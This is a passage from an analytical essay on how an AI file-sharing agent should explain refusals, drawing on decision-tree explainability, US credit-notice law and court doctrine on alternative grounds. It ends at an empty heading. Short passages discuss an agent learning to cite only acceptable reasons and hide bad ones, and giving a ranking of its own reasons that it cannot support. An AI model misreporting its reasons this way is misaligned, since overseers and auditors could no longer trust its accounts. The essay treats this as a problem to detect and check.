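A complete answer is also useful when the person cannot change the outcome. In the three benefit systems that Arunkumar V studied, applicants could do nothing to reverse between 45% and 86% of the denials that had several reasons, because facts such as citizenship were enough to disqualify them. An applicant who knows this can stop reapplying and object to the rule instead.

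Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, however, would find an unranked list inadequate. They hold that several explanations can be true while one is more central, and that the person should always get the central one. They accept that a bank can add practical advice, but they would call this a recommendation rather than an explanation.

### When one premise turns out to be wrong

Suppose the agent's access list was out of date and Maya was in fact authorised. If the agent had cited only her lack of authorisation, a manager who found the mistake would see no remaining reason for the refusal and might send the file by hand, putting personal data in an outsider's inbox. If the agent had given both reasons, the manager could correct the record and let the refusal stand.

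The refusal was equally well supported in both cases, but the manager could see that support only in the second case. The second ground's added safety depends on how likely each ground is to fail and whether they fail together. If the agent uses one staff directory to check both who may request files and who works for the company, an outdated directory could undermine both grounds.

Defenders of a single reason reply that an agent with five reasons can drop any one of them with little consequence, which is true if nobody keeps track. But an operator can discourage careless additions by logging each withdrawn reason as an error. The agent that cited office hours on Monday and ignored them on Thursday also left a record of its bad reason. If it had cited only its best reason, its operator would not have found out that it was treating office hours as a ground for refusal.

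### Many grounds, none of them enough

Another defence of giving many reasons comes from people who think good decisions usually rest on many considerations. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a post for the charity evaluator GiveWell by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, contrasts two ways of deciding. *Sequence thinking* means combining best guesses in a single model and accepting whatever follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the choice from several perspectives and limiting how much any uncertain one can count.

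Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help humanity to colonise space. In his example, a sequence thinker reduces the estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn to allow for various doubts. The space charity still has the higher estimate at one eight-thousandth of its original figure, because the imagined future is so large. A cluster thinker counts this result as one point for the space charity, but chooses the vaccine charity because it has the better organisation, expert support and track record of similar work.

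Karnofsky argues that a long chain of reasoning can fail because of one bad estimate. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions in favour of having one's body frozen after death, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the right figure for one of them were one in 100,000, the calculation would be badly wrong. Successful forecasters also tend to combine several models and distrust any that gives a wildly different answer. Karnofsky adds that a drunk person who has found a clever argument for jumping from a height should give more weight to the fact that people don't normally do that.

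He concedes that sequence thinking is easier to explain and discuss. He has seen intelligent cluster thinkers give one rather unconvincing reason when asked why they believe something, and he suspects they were weighing many others they could not easily put into words. A demand for one reason can produce the same result in an AI agent. The agent that blocked a transfer because of its hour, device and wording might mention only the unfamiliar device. An auditor would soon find transfers it approved from unfamiliar devices and conclude that its reason was false.

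A related view is that several weak arguments can justify more confidence than one fairly strong argument if they are independent, because a critic would have to find a separate fault in each. But independence is hard to establish. For example, an urgent transfer request sent at three in the morning from a borrowed laptop has three warning signs of fraud, but the finance director being on a trip abroad could explain all of them. Weak arguments are also easy to find for almost any conclusion, so a fair assessment of the request would include the signs that it was genuine.

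These arguments support using many considerations and reporting them, but not stacking them, because none of the cluster thinker's perspectives was enough alone.

### Lists too long to read

The file agent has two sufficient reasons, but other systems can have trillions. Decision trees, which sort each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, are among the easiest models to understand. Yet *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of sufficient reasons for one decision by a tree can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the tree uses few questions for any one case.

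The number of sufficient reasons grows because some of them draw on branches that the case does not take. Suppose both answers to a tree's first question lead to branches that would admit the applicant, and the branches ask about different things. Some sufficient reasons combine the applicant's actual first answer with a reason from the branch it leads to. Others combine a reason from each branch, which makes the first answer irrelevant. If each branch has *r* reasons, the tree has *r* + *r*². Starting from one reason in a tree with one question, the count can therefore reach 2 with two questions per case, 6 with three, 42 with four, 1,806 with five and 3,263,442 with six.

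Audemard and colleagues found large numbers of sufficient reasons in practice too. They trained decision trees on standard datasets and, for individual decisions, counted the sufficient reasons, the shortest sufficient reasons, and the minimal sets of facts that would reverse the decision if changed.

| Dataset | Median number of sufficient reasons | Median number of shortest sufficient reasons | Median number of minimal changes that reverse the decision |
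|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk (COMPAS) | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Spam email | 15,712 | 4 | 50 |
| Lending | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 | 157 |

Some say the full set of sufficient reasons for a decision can be so large that people could hardly understand it and a computer often could not list it. But giving only one reason is not informative enough, because two sufficient reasons for the same decision may have little in common.

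A list can also be too long with far fewer than thousands of reasons. When Arunkumar V asked small models for every rule, they cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the eleven models a larger share of those facts were irrelevant to the denial. When there were four or more separate reasons, the small models gave a way to reverse the denial only 43% of the time, even when asked for every rule. A bank could also draw attention away from an applicant's age by listing it ninth among twelve reasons, and still truthfully say that it had disclosed everything.

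### Complete answers that stay short

Requiring an AI to state every sufficient reason works best when a written rule has only a few grounds, as in the file and housing cases. The operator should work out the reasons from the rule and give them to the model to put into words. When Arunkumar V did this with three models, an average of 95% of their explanations offered a way out of the denial. When a much stronger model, Gemma-4-31B, explained denials without seeing the rules, its rate fell from 97% to 58%.

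When there are more reasons, a system can sometimes state them all without listing each one. Darwiche and Ji discuss Luna, a college applicant with four reasons for admission, each sufficient on its own. One sentence covers all four: she comes from a rich hometown, and she either has both good grades and work experience, or passed the entrance exam and has at least one of good grades, work experience and an earlier application. That sentence also shows that the college would have rejected her if her hometown had not been rich.

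No one could follow a sentence that covered the lending model's hundreds of trillions of reasons. The bank can instead tell the applicant which changes would reverse the decision, starting with the smallest. Half of the cases had 157 or fewer such changes, and the median change involved three facts. If the bank lists only changes that the applicant can make, it may hide that their age mattered, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh fear. It can prevent this by also stating the facts that are part of every sufficient reason, which Audemard and colleagues can compute quickly for a decision tree. The median lending case had eight such facts, and age would be one of them for the 65-year-old in the example.

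An auditor can use a fuller record than the applicant can, because software can search it for a protected feature or a reason that contradicts an earlier decision. It may also be unsafe to give every reason to the person who asked. Arunkumar V notes that listing every reason for denying access to a computer system can help an attacker probe its rules, whereas a benefits applicant who hears only one reason may lose time and money. For eligibility decisions, Arunkumar V advises naming every reason or saying that more than one applies. The file agent could say that more than one reason applies if it did not want to reveal what was in the file. Maya would still not know the other reasons, but she would know on Monday that approval alone would not get the file sent.

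## The case for ranking reasons and labelling the backups

On Monday the agent could have given Maya a short answer that still spared her two days of chasing an approval. It could have named the reason that stopped her request, then added the other reason and marked it as a backup. On this view, the agent should label every backup to show whether it would have been enough by itself and whether the agent weighed it before or after deciding.

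### Three ways to refuse Maya

Suppose the agent's software checks authorisation first and refuses at once when that check fails. It looks at the file and the recipient only while preparing its reply.

| Version | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| One reason | "I can't send this file because you are not authorised to request it." |
| Unranked list | "I can't send this file. You are not authorised to request it, it contains personal data, and the consultant is outside the company." |
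| Ranked and labelled | "I stopped at the first check: you are not authorised to request this file. After refusing, I also found that it contains personal data and that the consultant is outside the company. Those two facts together would have been enough to refuse, though neither would be alone. Approval by itself won't get the file sent." |

Everything in the unranked list is true, but Maya can't tell from it whether she has to fix one, two or three things. She can see from the ranked version that she needs approval and must also change one of the other two facts.

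The ranked version also avoids the word "because", which Darwiche and Hirth would reserve for decisions with a single sufficient reason. An agent that says "I stopped at the first check" reports what happened without claiming that the refusal depended on that check. It therefore doesn't have to call a reason decisive when none was, which is the main difficulty for the one-reason view.

A backup reason counts fully as a second ground if the agent weighed it before deciding and it would have been enough on its own to justify the refusal. A reason that the agent weighed beforehand but that would not have been enough alone, such as the odd hour of a transfer request, may have contributed alongside others. A reason that the agent found afterwards can justify the refusal but cannot have caused it. If it would not have been enough alone either, the agent might as well leave it out. The "before"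 label does not show that a reason affected the decision, because an agent can read a fact beforehand and still decide as it would have without it.

Labels like these answer some of the objections to both other views. By writing "After refusing, I also found", the agent admits that it found the reason after deciding, which Yudkowsky suspected people of hiding. If Maya proves that she was authorised all along, the agent has to withdraw its top reason before it can fall back on the next, and anyone reading the exchange will notice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh wanted people always to get the central explanation, which can be hard to find in an unranked list.

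But "main reason" needs a definition when no reason was decisive. For the file agent, it can mean the first check that failed. A lender that adds up points has no first check, so its main reasons are the factors that lost the applicant the most points. US credit law has rules for both kinds of decision.

### What lenders must tell rejected applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other characteristics. Since a 1976 amendment, it has also required them to give reasons when they turn people down. According to the legislative history quoted in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, lenders who know they must explain themselves will be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants will learn where their credit falls short.

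The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, oversees Regulation B, the rule that puts this into practice. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the denial. A lender may not simply tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or fell short of its qualifying score. It may send the reasons with the denial or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

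The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not fix or cap the number of reasons a lender gives, but it advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The commentary gives no evidence for choosing four. Lenders that use scoring systems must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, so a lender with five principal reasons should disclose all five.

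The reasons in the notice must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must relate to what that officer reviewed in the applicant's record. If the lender had enough information to decide and turned the applicant down, it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason, even if a document was missing. The lender also cannot add an objection it thought of after the denial, so in effect every reason has to qualify for the "before" label.

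The CFPB accepts two methods of finding the principal reasons in a credit scoring system, and any other that produces substantially similar results. With both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for each factor. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

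| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 30 | 47 | 17 | 40 | 10 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 102 | | 100 | |

The first method ranks credit history first and income last, and the second reverses that order. A lender that named two reasons would cite credit history and length of employment under the first method, and income and length of employment under the second. The applicant couldn't learn from either notice whether fixing both would be enough. If she raised her credit history and length of employment to the averages of those who just passed, she would have 92 points and the lender would turn her down again. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. It can write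 "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

Points of this kind are cumulative reasons, so the lender can rank them by size. Each of the file agent's two grounds is enough to refuse, and neither is bigger than the other. The closer parallel is what the CFPB calls automatic denial, where a single fact, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, rules out a loan, and the lender must disclose that specific fact.

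The rule for lenders that decide in two stages is closer still. Some lenders score an application first and pass it to a loan officer only if the score is high enough. The reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the officer turns down someone who passed the scoring stage, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed, even if the score already covered the same factors. The reasons must come from both stages only when the score falls into a grey band and the officer then turns the applicant down. Under a rule like this, the file agent would cite authorisation, the check that Maya failed, and could not present the personal data as a reason it had acted on.

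Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does require a ranking. A lender that used a credit score in denying a loan must list the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition, which puts the factors in order of their effect on the score. But the factors that lowered the score may differ from the reasons for the denial, and the CFPB warns lenders that listing them does not fulfil their duty to give the principal reasons.

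Neither statute requires lenders to state which factors would have been enough alone, which is the label that would have helped Maya most. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant could then spot a wrong income figure, but the data alone would not tell her what counted against her.

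### Lenders that use AI

Regulation B makes no exception for lenders that use machine-learning models to make decisions, and the CFPB has twice issued guidance on what this means. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

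The 2023 circular dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on a sample form. The CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason if a model turned down an applicant because of their profession, even if the lender believed the profession affected future earnings. If a bank cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the bank would likely have to give details, such as the type of shop.

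The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents that it decided not to enforce during a review, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the withdrawal notice does not question the guidance's content or conclusions.

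Lenders' duties have changed little, because they come from Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The ban on ticking the closest available factor, for example, is in the regulation's appendix. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists no changes to denial notices. The three changes it lists concern policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes. But lenders have lost the regulator's interpretation of how the rule applies to opaque models, so a lender accused of giving vague reasons now has more room to dispute the accusation.

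### What would have happened anyway

When the agent labels a backup reason as enough by itself, it claims that it would still have refused without the main reason. US courts test counterfactual claims of this form under a rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977).

Doyle was an Ohio schoolteacher without tenure. He had quarrelled with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they served him, and another teacher had slapped him in an argument. In February 1971 he told a radio station about a memo from his principal on how teachers should dress, and the station announced it as news. About a month later the school board decided not to rehire him. When he asked why, the superintendent wrote that he had shown a lack of tact, citing the call to the radio station and an obscene gesture to students in the cafeteria.

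The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the call. The trial court ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision, whatever its other grounds. The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside, reasoning that the trial court's rule could leave a teacher the board was going to let go anyway better off for having made a protected call. Under the Supreme Court's test, the employee must first show that protected conduct was a motivating factor. The employer can then still win by proving that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without that factor. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the "same-decision defense".

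The superintendent's letter listed reasons without ranking them. It left out whether Doyle would have lost his job for the gesture alone, and nearly six years later the Supreme Court sent the case back because it could not tell how the lower courts would have answered that question.

The letter was also candid, which hurt the board because the trial court treated it as proof that the phone call had influenced the decision. A more cautious superintendent would have mentioned only the gesture, which would have made Doyle's case harder to prove. If an operator penalises an agent during training for admitting to bad reasons, the agent may likewise learn to cite only good ones. This is a reason to trust labels the operator takes from records more than labels the agent chooses.

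The Supreme Court also distinguished what the board *could* have done from what it *would* have done. Doyle had no tenure, so the board could have let him go for no reason at all, but this did not show that it would have. The same distinction matters whenever an agent's policy permits a refusal without requiring one. Suppose the policy allows the agent to refuse requests made outside office hours. Maya asks for a file at midnight, and the agent lists the hour as a backup reason that would have been enough for it to refuse. If the agent's records show that it usually sends files at midnight, that label is false, because the hour could have justified a refusal but would not have led to one.

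The burden of proof carries over well to AI. The company should have to show that the backup reason would have been enough for the agent to refuse, because the company can restore Maya's authorisation in a copy of the agent and ask again, and Maya cannot. Its task is easier than the school board's, since nobody can rerun the board's 1971 decision without the phone call, and a court has to rely on testimony and documents. The company can repeat the request as often as it likes, although if the model's answers vary, it will get a refusal rate rather than a yes or no.

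But the test was designed to decide lawsuits, and an auditor needs to know more. Suppose Maya once complained about the IT department, and a note about this in her staff record makes the agent more likely to refuse her requests. The agent would have refused her on Monday even without the note, so its decision passes the test. But the note could still lead it to refuse a borderline request next month. The college that favoured rich hometowns had the same kind of flaw, which did not affect Lisa's admission but would affect other people's. A ranked answer for an auditor should therefore also include any reason that played a part and should not have.

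### Rules for the agent itself

Credit law does not cover the file agent, and how it explains a refusal is largely up to the model's developer and the company that uses it. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which covers default behaviour on honesty, according to Guo and Wolfe (2026) in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post about measuring how well models follow the document. They call it a "north star", meaning that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to it, so its rules are targets and someone has to test whether a model meets them. OpenAI also revises the document. A revision announced in its *Model Release Notes* on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

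Other companies that build on a developer's model may not have to follow all of the developer's principles. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI committed to being open about significant adaptations of its models' behaviour. It encouraged outside developers to follow the same principles but did not require them to, because the principles "may not make sense in all cases".

A company that wants ranked reasons from its file agent can write a short rule itself. The agent would first name the first check that failed. It would then list any other ground that is sufficient for refusal under the written policy, and state whether it checked that ground before or after refusing. It would also tell the requester if it had not checked the remaining grounds.

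### When a model cannot rank its own reasons

A model may be unable to tell which of its reasons mattered most. If the file's name triggered the refusal, "I stopped at the first check" is false, and the labels make it more convincing than a plain list would be. A ranking also gives the agent more to get wrong, since five reasons can be ordered in 120 ways. Experiments are needed to find out how well models can report on themselves, but anyone who holds the middle view has to allow that models may do it badly.

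Some lenders use a separate method to explain a model's decision after the fact. In a note to its 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB said that such methods only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret. That standard is sensible, and an agent's description of its own refusal needs the same check.

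Some labels are easier to check than others. If the company has a written rule, anyone can use it to check whether a reason is enough to justify a refusal, and the agent can do so without insight into its own workings. The company still has to confirm that the agent follows the rule. If separate software looks up the access list and scans the file, logs can show whether each check came before or after the decision. Logs are much less useful if the model receives all the facts in one prompt and writes its refusal in one go.

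The hardest label to apply is the one saying that a reason comes first because it weighed most. Sometimes no single order is correct, even to someone who can see all the workings. The lender in the example knows exactly how many points each factor contributed, yet two accepted methods rank the factors in opposite orders. The lender can at least choose one method in advance and tell applicants which it uses, so that it cannot pick the more flattering order case by case.

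For these reasons the operator should supply the labels wherever it can, and the agent should drop any that nobody can support. An agent with a written rule but no useful log could tell Maya: "Two separate grounds rule this out. You are not authorised, and the file would take personal data outside the company. I can't tell which of them led me to refuse." Maya would lose almost nothing, because she needs to know which grounds are enough to block her request, not which weighed most. An auditor would lose more but would know what still needed testing, whereas a made-up ranking could send them to examine the wrong cause.

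The company can also check the labels against what the agent does later. Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that US lenders generally have to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome, and a company could keep its agent's reasons for as long. Suppose that in this period 200 authorised people ask the agent to send personal data outside the company, their requests have no other problems, and the agent refuses 190 of them. Its claim that this reason would have been enough by itself to refuse then holds about 95% of the time, and an auditor should start with the ten files it sent.

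## How much weight courts give to alternative grounds

When the file agent refuses Maya and adds a backup ground, other people may later want to rely on that ground. A colleague might plan a project on the assumption that personal data never goes to outside consultants. A manager might treat it as settled that this file contains personal data. They need to know whether a ground the agent didn't need deserves as much reliance as one that was the only basis for a decision. Judges face the same question when an earlier judgment rests on alternative holdings, and US courts answer it differently depending on who wants to rely on the second ground and for what.

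### Holding and dictum

A court's opinion explains its decision in one dispute and also guides later cases. The part that later courts must follow is the *holding*. Everything else is *dictum*, which they may find persuasive but can disregard. Tyler's *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2020) uses the example of a park that bans vehicles. A court overturns the conviction of someone who rode a tricycle there, reasoning that human-powered objects are not vehicles. That reason is the holding. A later court could ignore any remark the judge added about electric scooters.

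A judge who dislikes an earlier decision therefore has a motive to call the inconvenient part dictum. An appeals court did this in a Tennessee company's dispute over the commission on a Mississippi land sale. The company had not registered to do business in Mississippi, so state law barred it from suing in the state's courts. An old Supreme Court case had let such companies sue in federal court instead. The Supreme Court had since called that case obsolete, but in the same decision it also ruled that an earlier judgment barred the plaintiff's claim. The appeals court treated the ruling on the earlier judgment as the real basis for the decision and disregarded what the Supreme Court had said about the old case.

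In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woods v. Interstate Realty Co.* (1949), Justice Douglas wrote that if a court gives several grounds for its decision, "none can be relegated to the category of obiter dictum". The rule comes from the Court's *United States v. Title Insurance & Trust Company* (1924), where one side argued that an earlier ruling did not count because the court had given a second ground that was enough to support the result alone. "The premise of the contention is right, but the conclusion is wrong", the Court replied, since both grounds were the judgment of the court. Judges still use the rule. Go Syfert's citation page for the 1924 case lists a Connecticut decision that quoted it in 2026.

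### If a holding must be necessary

The *Woods* rule is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of a holding. In most US courts, a statement is a holding only if it was necessary to the outcome. If a court gives two sufficient grounds, neither was necessary, so the decision would seem to have no holding. Tyler mentions this as a well-known difficulty, and *Defining Dicta* (Abramowicz and Stearns, 2005) treats it as a reason to give up the usual definition.

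They trace the definition to a test that Eugene Wambaugh, a legal scholar, published in the nineteenth century. A reader inserts a word that reverses the meaning of a statement in the opinion, then asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision. If it could, the statement is dictum. Both grounds for refusing Maya count as dicta under this test, because the agent would still have refused on the other ground alone. The same overdetermination left the file agent without a decisive reason, and it also arises when researchers test language models by removing one reason at a time.

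Wambaugh largely accepted the result. He thought a case with two such grounds could not be an authority of the strongest kind on either, though it had some authority on both. Abramowicz and Stearns reject the test because it would treat much more than alternative holdings as dictum. A court could nearly always have reached its result by some other argument it never considered, so if that possibility alone made the actual reasoning dictum, hardly any case would have a holding.

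They define a holding as the propositions along the court's chosen path or paths of reasoning that it actually decided, that are based on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. If a judge takes two paths, both count. A statement that leads away from the judgment is usually dictum, however carefully the judge considered it. If the agent had told Maya "you are authorised, but this file would take personal data outside the company", the first half of the sentence would be dictum.

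Judges have also tried to keep the word "necessary" but change its meaning. In a 2001 case, Judge Alex Kozinski pointed out that a colleague's test would turn two alternative holdings into dicta. He preferred an earlier ruling in which "necessarily" deciding an issue meant only that the court had undeniably decided it. Abramowicz and Stearns call this "creative redefinition" and object that it does nothing to stop judges from ruling on whatever they like.

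Tyler finds four meanings of "necessary" in recent Supreme Court opinions. Depending on the meaning, a holding may be only the proposition that these facts lead to this result, the main rationale, any point without which the result would have changed, or any point on the court's route to the result. A dispute over two cases shows that the choice of meaning can matter a great deal.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the immigration service was going to deport Chadha but agreed with him that part of the immigration statute was unconstitutional. Federal courts can hear only real disputes, so the Supreme Court had to explain why the two sides still had one. It gave two reasons: the House of Representatives had stepped in to defend the statute, and the service would have deported Chadha whatever it thought of the law.

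Thirty years later, *United States v. Windsor* raised the same problem. The Obama administration agreed with Edith Windsor that a federal law excluding same-sex couples from the definition of "spouse" was unconstitutional, but it refused her a spouse's tax benefits. The majority relied on *Chadha*'s second reason to find a real dispute. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called that reason "the purest dictum" because Congress's intervention in *Chadha* had already established that there was a real dispute.

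Scalia's argument also works in reverse. If the service's plan to deport Chadha was enough to create a real dispute, the intervention was superfluous, and a judge who wanted to discard that ground could call it dictum instead. The test lets later readers choose which of two sufficient grounds to discard. Tyler also points out a practical problem. The administration wanted the courts to strike the law down, but it had to decide whether to argue for this without knowing whether *Chadha* would allow the case to continue. Three justices thought *Chadha* had not settled the point, and two more votes could have ended the case.

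### What judges would do under each rule

Abramowicz and Stearns also defend the *Woods* rule by arguing that judges could more easily avoid setting precedents without it. If a second sufficient ground turned both grounds into dicta, a judge who wanted one side to win, but did not want to apply the same reasoning to anyone else, could add another ground. They mention *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which ended the dispute over that year's presidential election, as a case where the judges may have wanted a result without a precedent. The controlling opinion limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances". Without the *Woods* rule, a judge could get the same effect less conspicuously by adding a ground.

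An AI agent could avoid commitment in the same way if its operator counted a reason as a commitment only when the agent gave no other. An agent that gave five reasons would then be committed to none of them. Defenders of a single reason complain that an agent with five can drop any one with little consequence. The *Woods* rule partly answers this complaint, because it commits the agent to all five. Under that rule, the agent that cited office hours on Monday and ignored them on Thursday has contradicted itself, whatever other grounds it gave.

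Abramowicz and Stearns set out an argument on the other side in a footnote. They describe an "intellectual shell game" in which a judge who sees weaknesses in one argument moves on to a second, then a third, and never repairs any of them because no single argument has to be conclusive. They also accept that a judge might add grounds to make more law. They consider that risk small, because the judge could have made law on their favourite issue anyway, so adding grounds gives them extra power only over issues they care about less. Refusing to count the second ground would also leave open a question that the court had already considered.

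This does not fully answer the shell-game objection. Abramowicz and Stearns show that judges should be held to every ground they give. That doesn't mean every ground is equally well reasoned, and someone deciding whether to believe the second ground cares more about its quality than its legal status.

### What happened when one court changed its rule

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, in the western United States, has dropped the necessity requirement. Four of its judges proposed the change in 2001, in the case where Kozinski criticised his colleague's test, and a larger bench adopted it in 2005. A holding in the Ninth Circuit is now any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case, even if the outcome did not depend on it. Courts in Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota have a similar rule. This definition avoids the puzzle about alternative holdings because courts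 don't have to decide what was necessary.

Tyler studied whether the change affected how judges treated earlier decisions. A search for Ninth Circuit opinions from 1993 to 2013 that mentioned dicta returned 1,512 cases. In 408 of them, someone had asked the court to defer to one of its own earlier statements. Three people read each case and recorded whether the court had followed the statement, rejected it as dictum, or set it aside because the facts differed. They initially disagreed on about 16% of the cases and settled all of them on a second reading.

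After 2001, the predicted chance that the Ninth Circuit would follow its earlier statement in an average case rose by 19 percentage points. The types of case and the judges' politics did not explain the rise. Tyler found no significant change in the Second and Fifth Circuits, where a statement still had to be necessary to the decision to be binding. But Ninth Circuit judges also became more likely to avoid an earlier case by saying that its facts were different. One judge told Tyler that the new rule had not really limited her.

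He makes no causal claim, because the judges who adopted the rule also applied it, and both changes may have had a common cause. The rise began in 2002, well before the larger bench made the rule official. The study also covers disputed statements of every kind, not only second grounds. The study is some evidence that the definition of a holding influences what judges do, which sceptics about legal rules doubt. It can't show whether the statements judges followed were good.

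Tyler's main worry is that courts may decide alternative grounds less well. A court that decides an issue before it has to knows less about how its ruling will work in practice, and if that ruling is binding, later judges can't correct a mistake by calling it dictum. Several of the sixteen Ninth Circuit judges he interviewed said that making alternative grounds binding tempts colleagues with strong views to decide more than they need to when they have the votes. One compared the results to "Congress writing the healthcare bill". Another said it makes her write more cautiously, since nobody can later dismiss what she writes.

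### Whether the second ground binds the loser

A holding is a statement of law that applies to everyone, but courts also make findings that bind only the people in the case and those closely connected with them. Under *issue preclusion*, someone who has litigated an issue and lost cannot litigate it again. The issue may be a question of fact, such as whether one person deceived another. The rule applies only if the earlier court needed to decide the issue. When that court gave two sufficient grounds, it is unclear whether either was necessary, and the same problem arises in the law of precedent.

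When a court gives two grounds for a judgment, each sufficient alone, US law has differed on whether the loser is bound by them in later cases. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US case law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the first *Restatement of Judgments* (1942), both grounds bound the loser. The second (1982) reversed this in comment i to section 27, under which neither ground is binding if the loser did not appeal.

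The Colorado Supreme Court's *Stanton v. Schultz* (2010) reproduces the second Restatement's example. A sues B for the interest on a loan. The court finds that A obtained B's promise to repay by fraud and that A had released B from paying interest. Either finding is enough for B to win, and A does not appeal. When the loan itself falls due, A sues again. The release covered only the interest, so B needs the finding of fraud. The fraud is settled under the first Restatement, but B has to prove it again under the second.

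Two arguments favour the second Restatement's rule. A court that has one sufficient ground may not think as hard about the other. And a loser who faces one strong and one weak ground has little reason to appeal, because overturning the weak one would change nothing. If the release was obviously valid, A would have wasted money by appealing against the finding of fraud, even if that finding was wrong. Similarly, Maya knows on Monday that she lacks authorisation, so she has no reason to argue about whether the file contains personal data.

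Four U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected both arguments in *Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019). Wyoming had charged Clayvin Herrera, a member of the Crow Tribe, with hunting elk out of season in the Bighorn National Forest. He relied on an 1868 treaty that let the tribe hunt on "unoccupied lands of the United States". The tribe had already lost a case about hunting in the same forest in 1995. The appeals court had ruled on two grounds, that the treaty right ended when Wyoming became a state and that the forest was in any case occupied land.

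By 2019 the first ground was no longer valid, because the Supreme Court had repudiated the reasoning behind it. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the second ground was still valid and was enough to bind Herrera. He called the worry that courts consider alternative grounds less carefully "an unjustified assessment of the way in which courts do their work". He expected few losing parties to give up an appeal because of a second ground, and noted that the second Restatement's change of position rested on little more than one bankruptcy case, which the same court had later limited. He added that the 1995 case asked for a declaration of the tribe's rights, and that in such cases every issue the court resolves is part of what the parties asked for.

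The five justices in the majority let Herrera argue both points and decided both in his favour. They did not say which Restatement was right, because they had not agreed to hear that question. The dissenting justices noted that the Supreme Court had never decided it.

Alito's view is persuasive about that case. The tribe had spent ten pages of a brief arguing that the forest was unoccupied, and raised the point again when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, so neither worry about second grounds had come true. But this supports looking at what happened in the earlier case more than a rule that both grounds always bind, because a second ground that the loser fought at every stage deserves more trust than one that nobody examined.

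Under comment o to the same section, if an appeals court upholds one ground and declines to consider the other, only the ground it upheld binds the losing party. The first Restatement had the same rule, and most courts follow it.

Rod Schultz, the former prison guard in *Stanton v. Schultz*, asked for a new trial after he was convicted of abusing prisoners, because an alleged victim now denied that Schultz had beaten him. A federal judge refused on three grounds: Schultz could have found this evidence earlier, it served only to discredit other witnesses, and the jury would probably have convicted him anyway. The appeals court agreed with the first ground and did not consider the others. While that appeal was pending, Schultz sued his lawyers for failing to call the alleged victim as a witness. To win, he had to prove that he would otherwise have been acquitted. The Colorado Supreme Court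 allowed him to try to prove this, because no appeals court had reviewed the federal judge's finding that the jury would probably have convicted him anyway.

The California Supreme Court's *Samara v. Matar* (2018) gives the fullest explanation. Rana Samara sued two dentists over an implant. The trial court ruled for the one who had operated, finding both that she had sued him too late and that he had not caused her injury. On appeal, she conceded that she had sued too late but asked the court to reverse the causation finding because she feared the other dentist would use it against her. The appeals court upheld the judgment because she had sued too late, without ruling on causation. The other dentist did use the finding, and won in the trial court.

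The California Supreme Court ruled for Samara and overruled its own decision from 1865. A ground that an appeals court skipped is "no more deserving of finality" just because the court could decide the case without it. The dentist argued that binding Samara to a skipped ground would save time. The court was not convinced, because appeals courts would then feel pressure to review every ground in every case to prevent harm in later cases that might never be brought.

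### Leaving a ground unchallenged

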